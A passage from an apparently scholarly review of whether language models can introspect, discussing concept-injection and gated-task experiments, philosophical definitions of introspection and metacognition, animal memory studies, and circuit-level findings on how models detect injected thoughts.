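The four criteria in Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness (accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation) show more precisely what is missing. A model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate, but it isn't grounded if the model only repeats what its developers trained it to say. A model that infers from its odd replies that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its usual restrictions) fails the internality criterion. So does a steered model that notices its obsession with a topic only after writing several sentences about it. Metacognitive representation requires the model to register internally that it is in a state before or while it describes that state.

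Strictly speaking, the gated tasks fall outside the definition, because Lindsey limits it to what models put into words and a doubled sum isn't a description. He accepts, though, that a model could introspect without saying so, and the instruction in effect sets up a code in which 74 means "I sense anger" and 37 means "I don't". On this reading, Gemma-4-31B's answers when anger is the target are grounded, because adding or removing the injection changes them. They also satisfy internality, because the model has to choose between the two numbers before it has written anything.

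74 is accurate if it means that anger is active in the model, but false if it means that the message is angry. The score is the same either way, because the experimenters grade the sum and not the claim it stands for.

Metacognitive representation is even harder to establish. Lindsey's indirect evidence for it was that answering "yes" takes a further step beyond the injected thought. Getting from anger to a doubled sum also takes a further step, but so does getting from an angry message to a doubled sum, and nobody takes that as evidence that the model represents its own state. The extra step shows that the model used a representation of anger, but not that it represented itself as having one.

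Lindsey's question has an advantage here because the model has to compare its activations with the context. Checking whether anger is present isn't enough to tell whether a thought is unexpected. The gated tasks add a test of which concept is present, but they omit this comparison, since the model only has to find the concept to follow the instructions.

The comparison could still be shallow. Lindsey suggests that a mechanism that responds when activations depart from their usual values might be enough. He thinks the most mundane explanation of all his results is a set of separate circuits, each with a narrow function and perhaps borrowed from processes unrelated to introspection. To show how behaviour can mislead, he cites earlier work on how models distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. The circuit that determines whether a model knows about something seems to be separate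 from the circuits that retrieve the knowledge, so a model can answer a question about what it knows without examining the knowledge itself.

### Causal links and privileged access

One reply to the sceptic is that requiring metacognitive representation is too demanding, and that a suitable causal link between a state and its use is enough. The best-developed version comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They describe this definition as lightweight because it doesn't require the model's access to its states to be immediate or better than anyone else's. The definition follows philosophers who think people learn about their own minds much as they learn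 about other people's, by interpreting behaviour.

Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases. In one, they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They concluded that Gemini was imitating human writers and that its account had no relevant link to its internal workings.

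The other case concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection. They offered the exchanges as illustrations and did not measure how often such answers are right.

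By this standard, the gated tasks look like a clear success. The planted state causes the doubled sum, and the sum serves as a report of the state in the code that the instruction set up. Comșa and Shanahan also quote a definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish that fits the tasks even better, because it covers behaviour as well as reports. It defines introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it goes along.

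Both definitions, however, require what is in dispute, which is that the report describes an internal state or that the system represents its own states. A model that only takes the message to be angry does neither. If the causal link alone were enough, a model that doubles the sum for a truly angry user would also be introspecting. Even if the functional reply relaxes the demand for a special kind of access, it still needs some reason to think that the model is reporting or representing the state itself.

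Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a causal link between an internal state and a report of it is too weak a test for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes the temperature of a sleeping person, who then wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but the person learned about it just as anyone else in the room could. Song and colleagues therefore propose that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that philosophers use "privileged access" to mean the special relation people have to their own mental states.

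Song and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families on the temperature question. They varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when shown the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing.

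The gated tasks are much better evidence of privileged access than the temperature reports, because another model that saw only the transcript would have no evidence of the planted state. Lederman and Mahowald, who helped develop the stricter definition, later credited Lindsey's experiment with demonstrating privileged access, and the gated tasks plant states in much the same way.

The comparison is less clear when the third party can read activations. Someone who already has the anger direction can check for it with a few thousand multiplications, far less computation than Gemma-4-31B uses to process a single token. But Song and colleagues compare the model with a third party who has no special knowledge of the situation, and who would first have to derive the direction by running the model on many prompts. Whether the model has an advantage depends on whether one counts the work of deriving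 the direction.

Privileged access also doesn't answer the sceptic, because a model can have it without representing its own states. If a model treats injected anger as anger in the message, its answer still depends on information that no reader of the transcript has. The listener whom the drug affects is in the same position. A doctor can learn something from their raised hand that a recording of the speaker wouldn't reveal, but the listener doesn't know that they are the source of the anger. In a footnote closer to the sceptic's concern, Song and colleagues allow that the definition might have to exclude very low-level states. They say that using a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would not intuitively be introspection. A fixed threshold on one direction is close to such a shortcut.

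### Higher-order theories

The term "higher-order" also makes the SPAR team's claim sound stronger than a claim about conditionals because of how philosophers of mind use it. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state such as seeing a red apple is conscious only if its owner also has a suitable representation of being in that state. A reader who knows these theories will take a higher-order operation to be one in which the model represents itself as being in a state. Lindsey notes that people sometimes call the metacognitive representations in his last criterion higher-order thoughts, but he advises against drawing strong conclusions about machine consciousness from his results. The SPAR team make no claim about machine consciousness.

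In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to test an idea from these theories more directly, using an indicator from a 2023 list of possible signs of consciousness in AI by Patrick Butlin and colleagues. To meet it, a system must have a general way of forming beliefs and choosing actions, and must tend to update its beliefs based on what it learns by monitoring its own thinking. The researchers gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that the BBC had named New York as the capital of France. They treated the representations of "Paris" and "New York" as competing beliefs and measured how easily they could decode each one from the activations while the model reasoned. Strengthening one of the two representations successfully steered the final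 answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time.

They also found that the models could often learn from labelled examples to predict which of their own "beliefs" was dominant, and took this as support for metacognitive monitoring. The objections to the gated tasks apply here too. A model could match its current activations to the examples, or read off the strength of "Paris" directly, without representing either as a belief that it holds. The researchers define metacognition as a process in which internal signals that assess the model's own states inform its beliefs. It is hard to show that a signal assesses a state and is not just the state itself having its usual effects.

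### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Psychologists who study animals have argued over the same difficulty for more than twenty years. In a well-known 2001 experiment, Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, had them pick it out from several others. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a related study of an arctic fox, the monkeys' memory got worse as the delay grew, and they declined tests after long delays. They still did well on the tests they chose to take, even after a long delay. *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review, reports that monkeys were right more often on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not avoid.

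It is natural to conclude that a monkey knows whether it remembers. The monkey's task is also structured much like a gated task, because the strength of a memory, which no observer can see, determines which of two things the animal does.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that results of this kind have a simpler, first-order explanation, which assumes only that beliefs and desires come in degrees. A monkey with a strong memory of a picture has a strong belief about which picture will bring the better food, so it takes the test. If the memory is faint, the belief is weak, and the monkey prefers the smaller but certain reward. The strength of the memory determines what the monkey does, even if the monkey has no thoughts about its memory. In the same way, the strength of an anger pattern might determine whether a model doubles a sum, even if the model doesn't represent that it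 has the pattern.

Carruthers extended the theory to cover close calls by proposing that some species have a gatekeeping mechanism. When two conflicting plans are almost equally strong, the mechanism holds back action and prompts the animal to look for more information. Critics replied that a mechanism which assesses the outputs of other thinking is already metacognitive. The two sides could agree about how the mechanism works and still disagree about whether to call it metacognitive. The same could happen with language models if researchers found a circuit that checks for anger and switches the arithmetic.

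The psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote argue that metacognition requires knowledge of one's own cognitive state, which rules out various other conditional arrangements. One is telling apart internal physiological states, as an animal would if it learned to press one lever when hungry and another when full. Another is occasion setting, in which one stimulus determines how an animal should respond to a second. The doubling task resembles occasion setting, with the instruction as the first stimulus and the injection as the second.

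The experiments that followed Hampton's ruled out some simpler explanations. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that monkeys also tended to decline the test when experimenters gave them no picture to remember, so they had not merely learned to avoid long delays. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys answered and then bet on whether they were right. They bet high more often after correct answers than after mistakes. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two images had appeared close together, and were also more likely to avoid those tests.

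These results make it harder to explain the monkeys' choices by cues outside the animal. They are much weaker evidence against Carruthers's account, because a missing or confused memory would also produce a weak belief. More trials of the same type cannot distinguish the two accounts if both predict the same choices. The three kinds of turn in the gated tasks have the same problem.

The monkey experiments are better evidence than the gated tasks in one respect. How well a monkey remembers a picture is a fact about the monkey, and it would be odd to mistake it for a property of the picture. Models constantly attribute anger to the people whose words they process, so a model can easily mistake planted anger for a property of the message. But researchers who work on models have the advantage of being able to record and change every activation.

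One can take higher-order theories of consciousness seriously without thinking that whether a creature is conscious is all-important. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, Carruthers accepts that, on these theories, few non-human animals are likely to have conscious experiences. He denies that this would make their minds deeply different from ours, because consciousness might do very little in human thinking either.

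### Which parts of the dispute are about facts

Some of the disagreement about gated tasks would remain even if we knew exactly how the models work. Suppose researchers found that Gemma-4-31B uses a threshold on its own anger direction, which it selects by reading the instruction. Someone who cares only about causal links could say that the model introspects in a minimal way, while someone who follows Lindsey or the higher-order theorists would say that it doesn't, even though both agree about every activation and every answer. Nelson and Narens's model of metacognition, which many psychologists use, leaves room for both views. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes it as a meta-level that monitors and controls an object level and contains an imperfect model of it. A threshold that switches the arithmetic monitors and controls something, but whether it contains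 a model of anything depends on how simple a model can be.

The dispute also includes factual questions, such as whether a model mistakes injected anger for anger in the message. Researchers could ask a model to double the sum if anger is injected, but add one to it if the message has angry wording. A model that reliably distinguished the two would at least have information about where the anger came from, which the sceptic's account doesn't predict. That result would strengthen the SPAR team's claim, although a sceptic could still look for a difference in the strength or spread of the two patterns.

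If a model represents that anger is active in it, it should also be able to use that representation for many purposes, including ones for which it has seen no examples. The evidence so far is mixed. Gemma-4-31B succeeded with the same four emotions in both gated tasks, which suggests that it detects them the same way in both. Qwen3-32B failed on amendments, which fits a narrower mechanism, unless the failure came after detection. Even flexible use wouldn't be conclusive, because models can also use what they read in a message for almost any purpose.

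The most direct factual question is whether the model has a representation of its own state that is separate from the anger pattern and affects its behavior. If it does, suppressing that representation while leaving the anger pattern intact should stop the model from doubling. If the model instead treats the anger as if it were input, or doubles whenever the anger pattern exceeds a threshold, there is no such representation to suppress.

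## Whether models identify the concept or only notice a disturbance

To double a sum in response to anger but not fear, a model needs something in it that responds specifically to anger. If models detect only a disturbance in their activations, they aren't acting on an identified state, and it hardly matters whether they represent that state as their own. According to several studies since late 2025, detecting a general disturbance, or something even simpler, explains much of what models report about injections.

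A correct answer is stronger evidence on some questions than on others. A model can answer some questions correctly by noticing only that something has been disturbed, and others only because it has been made more likely to say the concept's name.

| What the model has to answer | Is a general sense of disturbance enough? | Is a push towards the concept's name enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone inject a thought? | Yes | No |
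| Which of ten sentences did the injection cover? | Yes | No |
| What was the thought about? | No | Yes |
| Was the thought about oceans? | No | Probably not |
| Which number does the concept have on a shuffled list? | No | Probably not |
| Should I double this sum? | No, if there are distractors | No |

Lindsey asked models whether they detected an injected thought and then what it was about. A model could therefore have sensed only a disturbance, said "yes", and then named the concept because the injection made that word more likely.

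### Naming the wrong concept

If models notice an injection in one way and name it in another, they should sometimes notice one without naming it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models, Lindsey's question with 821 concepts. Neither model reported a thought on any control trial (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). With an injection, Qwen reported a thought in up to 53.9% of its intelligible replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%.

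Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the concept, whereas a model that could partly identify the concept should make near misses, such as "ship" for "sailor". When Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may be giving a default answer once it has said "yes" and has to name something.

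They also changed naming without changing detection much. In one version, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the concept, so the answer was already in the text. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct names from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Qwen often answered "yes" or "no" with its first word, whereas wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words into the reply and correct names came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The injection stayed on while the model wrote, so a later answer gave it more time to pull the model away from "apple" and towards the right word.

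Switching the injection off before the reply hardly changed detection, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Mentions dropped only for injections at middle and late layers. At the earlier layers tested, Qwen mentioned the concept about as often as when the injection stayed on, so continued injection can't explain those mentions, and some trace of the concept must have remained in the cache.

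Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on which concept the experimenters inject. Their evidence is strong that models can notice an injection without being able to name the concept. It is weaker evidence that models have no usable information about the concept, because finding a word for a state is harder than checking whether a given word fits it. People who can't recall an actor's name often recognise it when they hear it. The gated tasks test recognition, since their instructions include the name of the emotion.

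### Whether "yes" means that the model noticed anything

Other researchers doubt that models detect even a disturbance. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. If d is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and the model has to say one or the other, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Because of this formula, the same push can noticeably change the answers to one question while barely affecting those to another. Raising d by 2 takes the probability of "yes" from 12% to 50% if d starts at −2, but only from 0.005% to 0.03% if it starts at −10. Models have a very low probability of answering "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. An injection could therefore push them towards "yes" as hard on that question as on the one about injected thoughts, and they would still answer "no" every time. Lindsey's control counted answers,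 so it could have missed such a push.

In the LessWrong post *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan (2026) measured the logits themselves in 14 open models from five families, injecting 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths. On average, injections moved models towards "yes" about as much on a question about injected thoughts as on whether the Earth is flat. The mean difference was 0.013 logits, and the margin of error included zero. But individual models varied widely. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters moved 4.14 logits further towards "yes" on the question about thoughts, while one with 32 billion moved 2.83 less.

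The best predictor of the shift was how sure the model had been beforehand. Sridharan suggests that an injection makes models less certain of everything, so a firm "no" drifts towards "yes" whatever the question. If so, a firm "yes" should drift towards "no", and in several models the answer to "Is the Earth round?" did. The explanation doesn't cover every case, since the smallest Gemma model drifted towards "yes" on the Earth question too, and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights became more likely to call an injected trial a control.

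*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reports a clearer case in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest injection at the first layer moved the model 3.19 logits towards "yes" on the question about thoughts and 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. Counting any movement towards "yes" as a detection gives the model 97.3% accuracy at that setting. But the model favoured "no" by 3.96 logits before the injection, so on average it still preferred "no" afterwards.

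These results are a reason to doubt any "yes" obtained without matched controls, but they don't show that all detection is an illusion. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and Sridharan averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Detection works only in a narrow range of settings, so an average can hide it. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team also objected in the comments that Sridharan left the injection on while the models answered, which adds much of the noise Sridharan measured.

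In the larger models, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on plain factual questions, the opposite of what we would expect if injections caused a general drift towards uncertainty. As further controls, they asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one setting it said "yes" to 29% of the questions about hands and 16.3% of those about the cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself. But at the layers where it mostly made this claim only about itself, it reported its own injections more often than it said "yes" to any of the controls. So large models do seem to notice something, although many individual reports of injected thoughts are weak evidence.

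### Disturbances that carry no concept

A general bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help a model locate a disturbance. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept while it processed one of them, and had it complete the statement "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE" with a number. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this only when the injection came in roughly the first ten of its 32 layers, and it did best in the first few.

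The model that seemed to detect nothing therefore had precise information about the disturbance's location and size. Hahami and colleagues think it relied on general-purpose machinery. A strange vector attracts attention, much as an odd word would. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer just after the injection increased its attention most for the disturbed sentence.

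Models can detect and locate disturbances that carry no concept, such as dropout and Gaussian noise. Fornasiere and colleagues also gave their eight models a single sentence, with no other to compare it with, and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings that left simple comprehension intact, most said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for Gaussian noise. The same disturbances did not make them say that an English sentence was in French. Sensitivity to disturbance seems to be more basic than detecting injected concepts. Even the pretraining-only version of Olmo3.1-32B could locate disturbances better than chance, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the ability to detect injected concepts to later training.

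Two of the eight models can detect something of a disturbance's nature as well as its presence. Qwen3-32B almost always says "dropout" when the choice is between "dropout" and "noise". But when Fornasiere and colleagues offered it the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter" instead, it had no strong preference between the words, and it correctly answered "jitter" for up to 86.7% of the sentences with noise. Its accuracy rose with the strength of either disturbance. None of the 50 pairs of unrelated labels they tried, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced this pattern. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B also learned less well from examples with the two labels swapped.

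So at least two models connect an unfamiliar change in their activations to roughly the right English word. Fornasiere and colleagues say they can't explain how. Perhaps masking makes a sentence seem incomplete and noise makes it seem distorted, and the models choose the word that fits the damage. This is still a difficulty for sceptics who think models mistake injections for features of the message, because it isn't clear what ordinary sentence would seem to a model like one with dropout.

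### Planted thoughts and suggestive prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also made the model's state unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. The model should report an injection here only if it reacts to anything odd, rather than to injections specifically.

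With only "injection" and "no injection" to choose from, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also frequently reported an injection when given only the suggestive prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen3-32B strongly preferred to say that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but also failed with three options. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

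Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity, but the reports are also compatible with models recognising the concept. A prompt about an obsession with bread presumably makes the model represent bread, so a model that recognised bread in its own activations might well report an injected thought about it. The gaslight condition tests whether models can tell where a state came from, not whether they can tell which concept it involves. Singh and colleagues accept in a footnote that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing their origin.

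Their result does help the sceptic in another way, because it suggests that a model can fail to distinguish a planted state from one caused by text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when, in one version of their prompt, they falsely told Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. The model detected injections about as well as when they described the method correctly.

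Lindsey's test of whether models can tell a thought from a text appears instead to suggest that they can identify the concept. He gave models an ordinary sentence and injected an unrelated concept over its tokens, then asked them either to copy out the sentence or to say what thought they noticed while reading it. Lindsey reports that every model did substantially better than chance on both tasks, and that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

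The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests require different things. To pass Lindsey's test, a model has to separate the content of the text from some other content, but it doesn't have to identify why the other content is there. The test with three options does require it to identify the cause. The tests also used different models. Singh and colleagues could not run theirs on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into them. Lindsey's test is some evidence that models have access to content, but the model answers with the concept's name, and traces of the injection in the cache may make that word more likely.

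### Measuring how much a model can tell

The strongest evidence that models identify the concept comes from an experiment in which the model answers with a number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switched the injection off, then showed the model a numbered list of all nine and asked which one had been injected. They shuffled the list between trials. Making the model more likely to say "death" does not directly make it more likely to answer "4", even if death is fourth on the list.

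They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the injected concept from the model's answer. If X is the injected concept and Y the answer, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the concept beforehand and H(X | Y) is what remains once one knows the answer. The unit is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way, so each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Three bits would settle a choice among eight concepts. A choice among nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, which is the perfect score here.

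A model that detected only a disturbance would score zero bits. With a plain description of the experiment, the score was 0.61 bits, which is about as informative as narrowing nine candidates down to six. With the explanatory document that raised detection to 39.9%, the score rose to 1.05 bits, equivalent to narrowing the nine to a little over four. The best of the 24 prompts tested gave 1.66 bits, which leaves just under three.

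Results for individual concepts varied widely around the average. With the best prompt, Qwen identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never identified cats or bread. Mutual information also measures how consistently the answers match the injected concepts, not whether they are correct. A model that answered "bread" for every injection of cats and "cats" for every injection of bread would score as high as one that named both correctly. The rates for individual concepts are therefore better evidence that Qwen connects some of the patterns to the right words.

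Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained the identification rates with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model stopped there. The signal was strongest at about layer 62 of 64 and faded before the output, so the 1.66 bits are what an observer could recover just before the end. The model's answers contain less information.

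Lederman and Mahowald object that such measurements show that the effects of an injection persist, but not that the model recognises them. An attention head might match the cached trace of the concept "death" with the word "death" on the list and pass on that word's number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. They claim only that the model can report on interventions in a way that depends on the concept, not that it monitors its own states. Qwen was best at identifying the concept under a prompt that left it no better than chance at detecting whether one had been injected.

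It is also unclear how far these results extend to other models. Prompts that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detect injections also tended to help it identify them, with a correlation of 0.68, but two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed no significant correlation. The explanatory document even reduced Llama's detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

However, random noise of the same size as the concept vectors hardly moved Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards "yes", so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain its detections. This is compatible with the result for Gaussian noise, because Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer and chose strengths that each model could notice, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues only matched the noise to the size of their concept vectors. A meaningful direction may affect later layers more than a random one of equal length.

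Another line of evidence that models identify the concept is weaker. Ji-An and colleagues, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, computed labels from a model's activations and showed that the model could learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could often predict such labels from the vectors that represent the input words before any layer has changed them. For labels that described how strongly Gemma-3-27B held a correct belief, such a classifier was right 57% of the time and the model itself 48%. The classifiers learned from more examples than the model saw, so this doesn't prove that the model used the same information, but it didn't need to use its internal states to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues also used randomly assigned labels to choose the direction that Llama-3.1-8B had to report on, so that the direction no longer tracked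 the meaning of the sentences. The model then did little better than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

This criticism does not touch the injection experiments, where, as Singh and colleagues agree, the text gives the model no clues.

### What distractors add

Sridharan also ran an experiment that comes close to a gated task. The prompt asked whether the model had detected a thought about, for example, oceans, and the injected concept was either oceans or something very different, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models leaned significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched. Yet on gated tasks, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B doubled the sum for the named emotion and mostly didn't for the distractors, even though anger and fear ought to be harder to tell apart than oceans and masquerades.

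Several differences could explain this. The SPAR team switched the injection off before the answer, adjusted its strength to what each model could tolerate, and gave examples. The kind of answer may matter too. If training to refuse also teaches models to deny having internal states, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests, they would avoid answering "yes" but not giving a doubled sum. The gated tasks may therefore reveal information that a direct question does not. Running the mismatch experiment on Gemma-4-31B with the SPAR team's settings, once with "yes" and "no" as the answers and once with sums, could test this.

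The distractor trials are strong evidence against the idea that these two models only notice a disturbance, because they would then have doubled for the wrong emotions too. But there is also evidence against a general ability to identify whichever concept is active. Such an ability should work for fear and disgust, and Gemma-4-31B did much worse with those two than with the other four emotions.

Similarly, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could identify programming but not bread, and Singh and colleagues found that detection rates varied considerably between concepts. Part of this variation probably comes from the vectors. Hahami and colleagues report that accuracy at finding the disturbed sentence was perfect for some concepts. That task does not depend on what the concept means, so some vectors must be easier to notice than others. Another part may come from how closely the planted pattern resembles the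 one the concept's name produces in the model. If the match is close, the model can connect the pattern to the instruction, but otherwise it may notice only that something is odd, or notice nothing.

Sorting the SPAR team's results by injected and target emotion could help to separate these possibilities. If injected fear makes Gemma-4-31B double the sum when the target is sadness, the model is responding to the vector's content but mistaking fear for sadness. If injected fear never makes it double the sum, whatever the target, the vector may not be reaching the part of the model that makes the choice.

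Current evidence suggests that most of the names models give for planted thoughts are guesses, and that models could make many of their detections by noticing only a disturbance. A few models can use information about which concept is present, but only for some concepts, and only when the prompt names the concept. That is enough to support the SPAR team's claim that Gemma-4-31B responds to anger as anger. A sceptic can still argue that the model treats the anger as something in the message, and the failures in the gaslight condition make that argument more plausible, although they occurred in other models.

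## What the inside of the model shows

The rival explanations predict the same answers on a gated task, so they can differ only in the steps between the injection and the answer. Researchers can search those steps for a detection signal, an internal quantity that is distinct from the planted concept, depends on whether the concept is present, and determines what later layers do. The own-state explanation requires such a signal, but whether the explanation holds also depends on what the signal represents.

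Two studies have traced signals of this kind in tasks simpler than gating. In one, the models report whether an injection has occurred, and in the other they also report where.

### How an injection overturns a default "no"

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces Gemma3-27B's reports of injected thoughts mainly to the MLPs. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model Lindsey's question. Switching off any one attention layer after the injection hardly changed how often the model detected the injection. When they replaced the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average output without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component.

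To see what these MLPs compute, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP but split its computation into many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The features that push the model hardest towards "no", called gate features, are typically most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. In ordinary text, many of them respond just before or during a negative answer to a question.

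The model's default answer is therefore "no", and an injection has to suppress it. The features that do this, which the researchers call evidence carriers, are most common in the layers just after the injection and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers responds only to some disturbances. An injection of "granite" activates a carrier for geological terms, for example, while other carriers respond to interjections or informal changes of subject. When the researchers disabled all the carriers for the main gate feature, that feature's activation roughly doubled for the six concepts they examined.

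The gate features affect the model's answer. When the researchers set the top gate features in injection trials to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the concept vector was still there. They also copied the suppressed values from injection trials into trials without an injection, and the model then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of them. So the detection signal alone can produce some "yes" answers.

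Naming the concept depends much less on these features. When the researchers wrote the model's reply up to "The thought is about", the model completed the sentence with the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gate features reset. Detection also works best when the concept is injected in the middle layers, whereas naming improves as the injection moves towards the later ones. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

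Macar and colleagues found evidence that the model's detection of a concept vector depends on more than a single direction that makes it say "yes". They split each vector into its component along the direction that best separates well-detected concepts from poorly detected ones, and the remainder. Giving well-detected concepts the component of a poorly detected one lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping the remainder instead lowered it nearly as much, to 44.4%. They also injected the difference between two concepts in both directions, from A to B and from B to A. A single "yes" direction could favour only one of the two, but the model reported both for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts.

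These results rule out a single direction as the explanation, but not every general push towards "yes". The gate features are active around many kinds of negative answers, so an injection might also make the model less likely to answer "no" to unrelated questions. Measuring the same features while the model answers those questions would show how specific the circuit is to questions about injected thoughts.

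### Where the detection circuit comes from

Gemma3-27B has little of this circuit as a base model, before it is trained to be an assistant. The base model reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as on trials with one. Its main gate feature still responds to injections, though much more weakly than after assistant training, while the paper's abstract calls the circuit absent in base models. Two other gate features do not respond at all.

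The developers of Olmo-3.1-32B released versions from successive stages of training, which let the researchers see when the ability appeared. It appeared at the stage that used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In the researchers' own training runs, this method raised the detection rate to 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they shuffled which reply in each pair was preferred, the gap was only 0.6 points. Training on the preferred replies alone left the model with more false alarms than detections. No particular subject in the training data was necessary, which suggests that the ability is a by-product of learning to choose between replies.

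Removing the refusal direction made the model report far more injections, but the main gate feature still responded to them as before. The gate features are therefore not just part of how the model refuses requests. The researchers suggest that this removal may open other routes for the evidence of an injection. They also trained a single fixed vector to improve reports and added it to the output of one MLP. On 100 concepts it had not been trained on, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. A fixed vector carries no information about which trials have an injection, so the model must already have had that information without using it.

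The circuit meets one requirement of the own-state explanation, since it contains a signal that is separate from the concept and affects the answer. But the signal is too general for a gated task. Carriers for granite and carriers for bread suppress the same gate features, so a gate feature can't distinguish anger from fear. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B mostly don't change the sum for distractors, so they must use another source of information about which emotion is present.

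### Separate parts for whether and where

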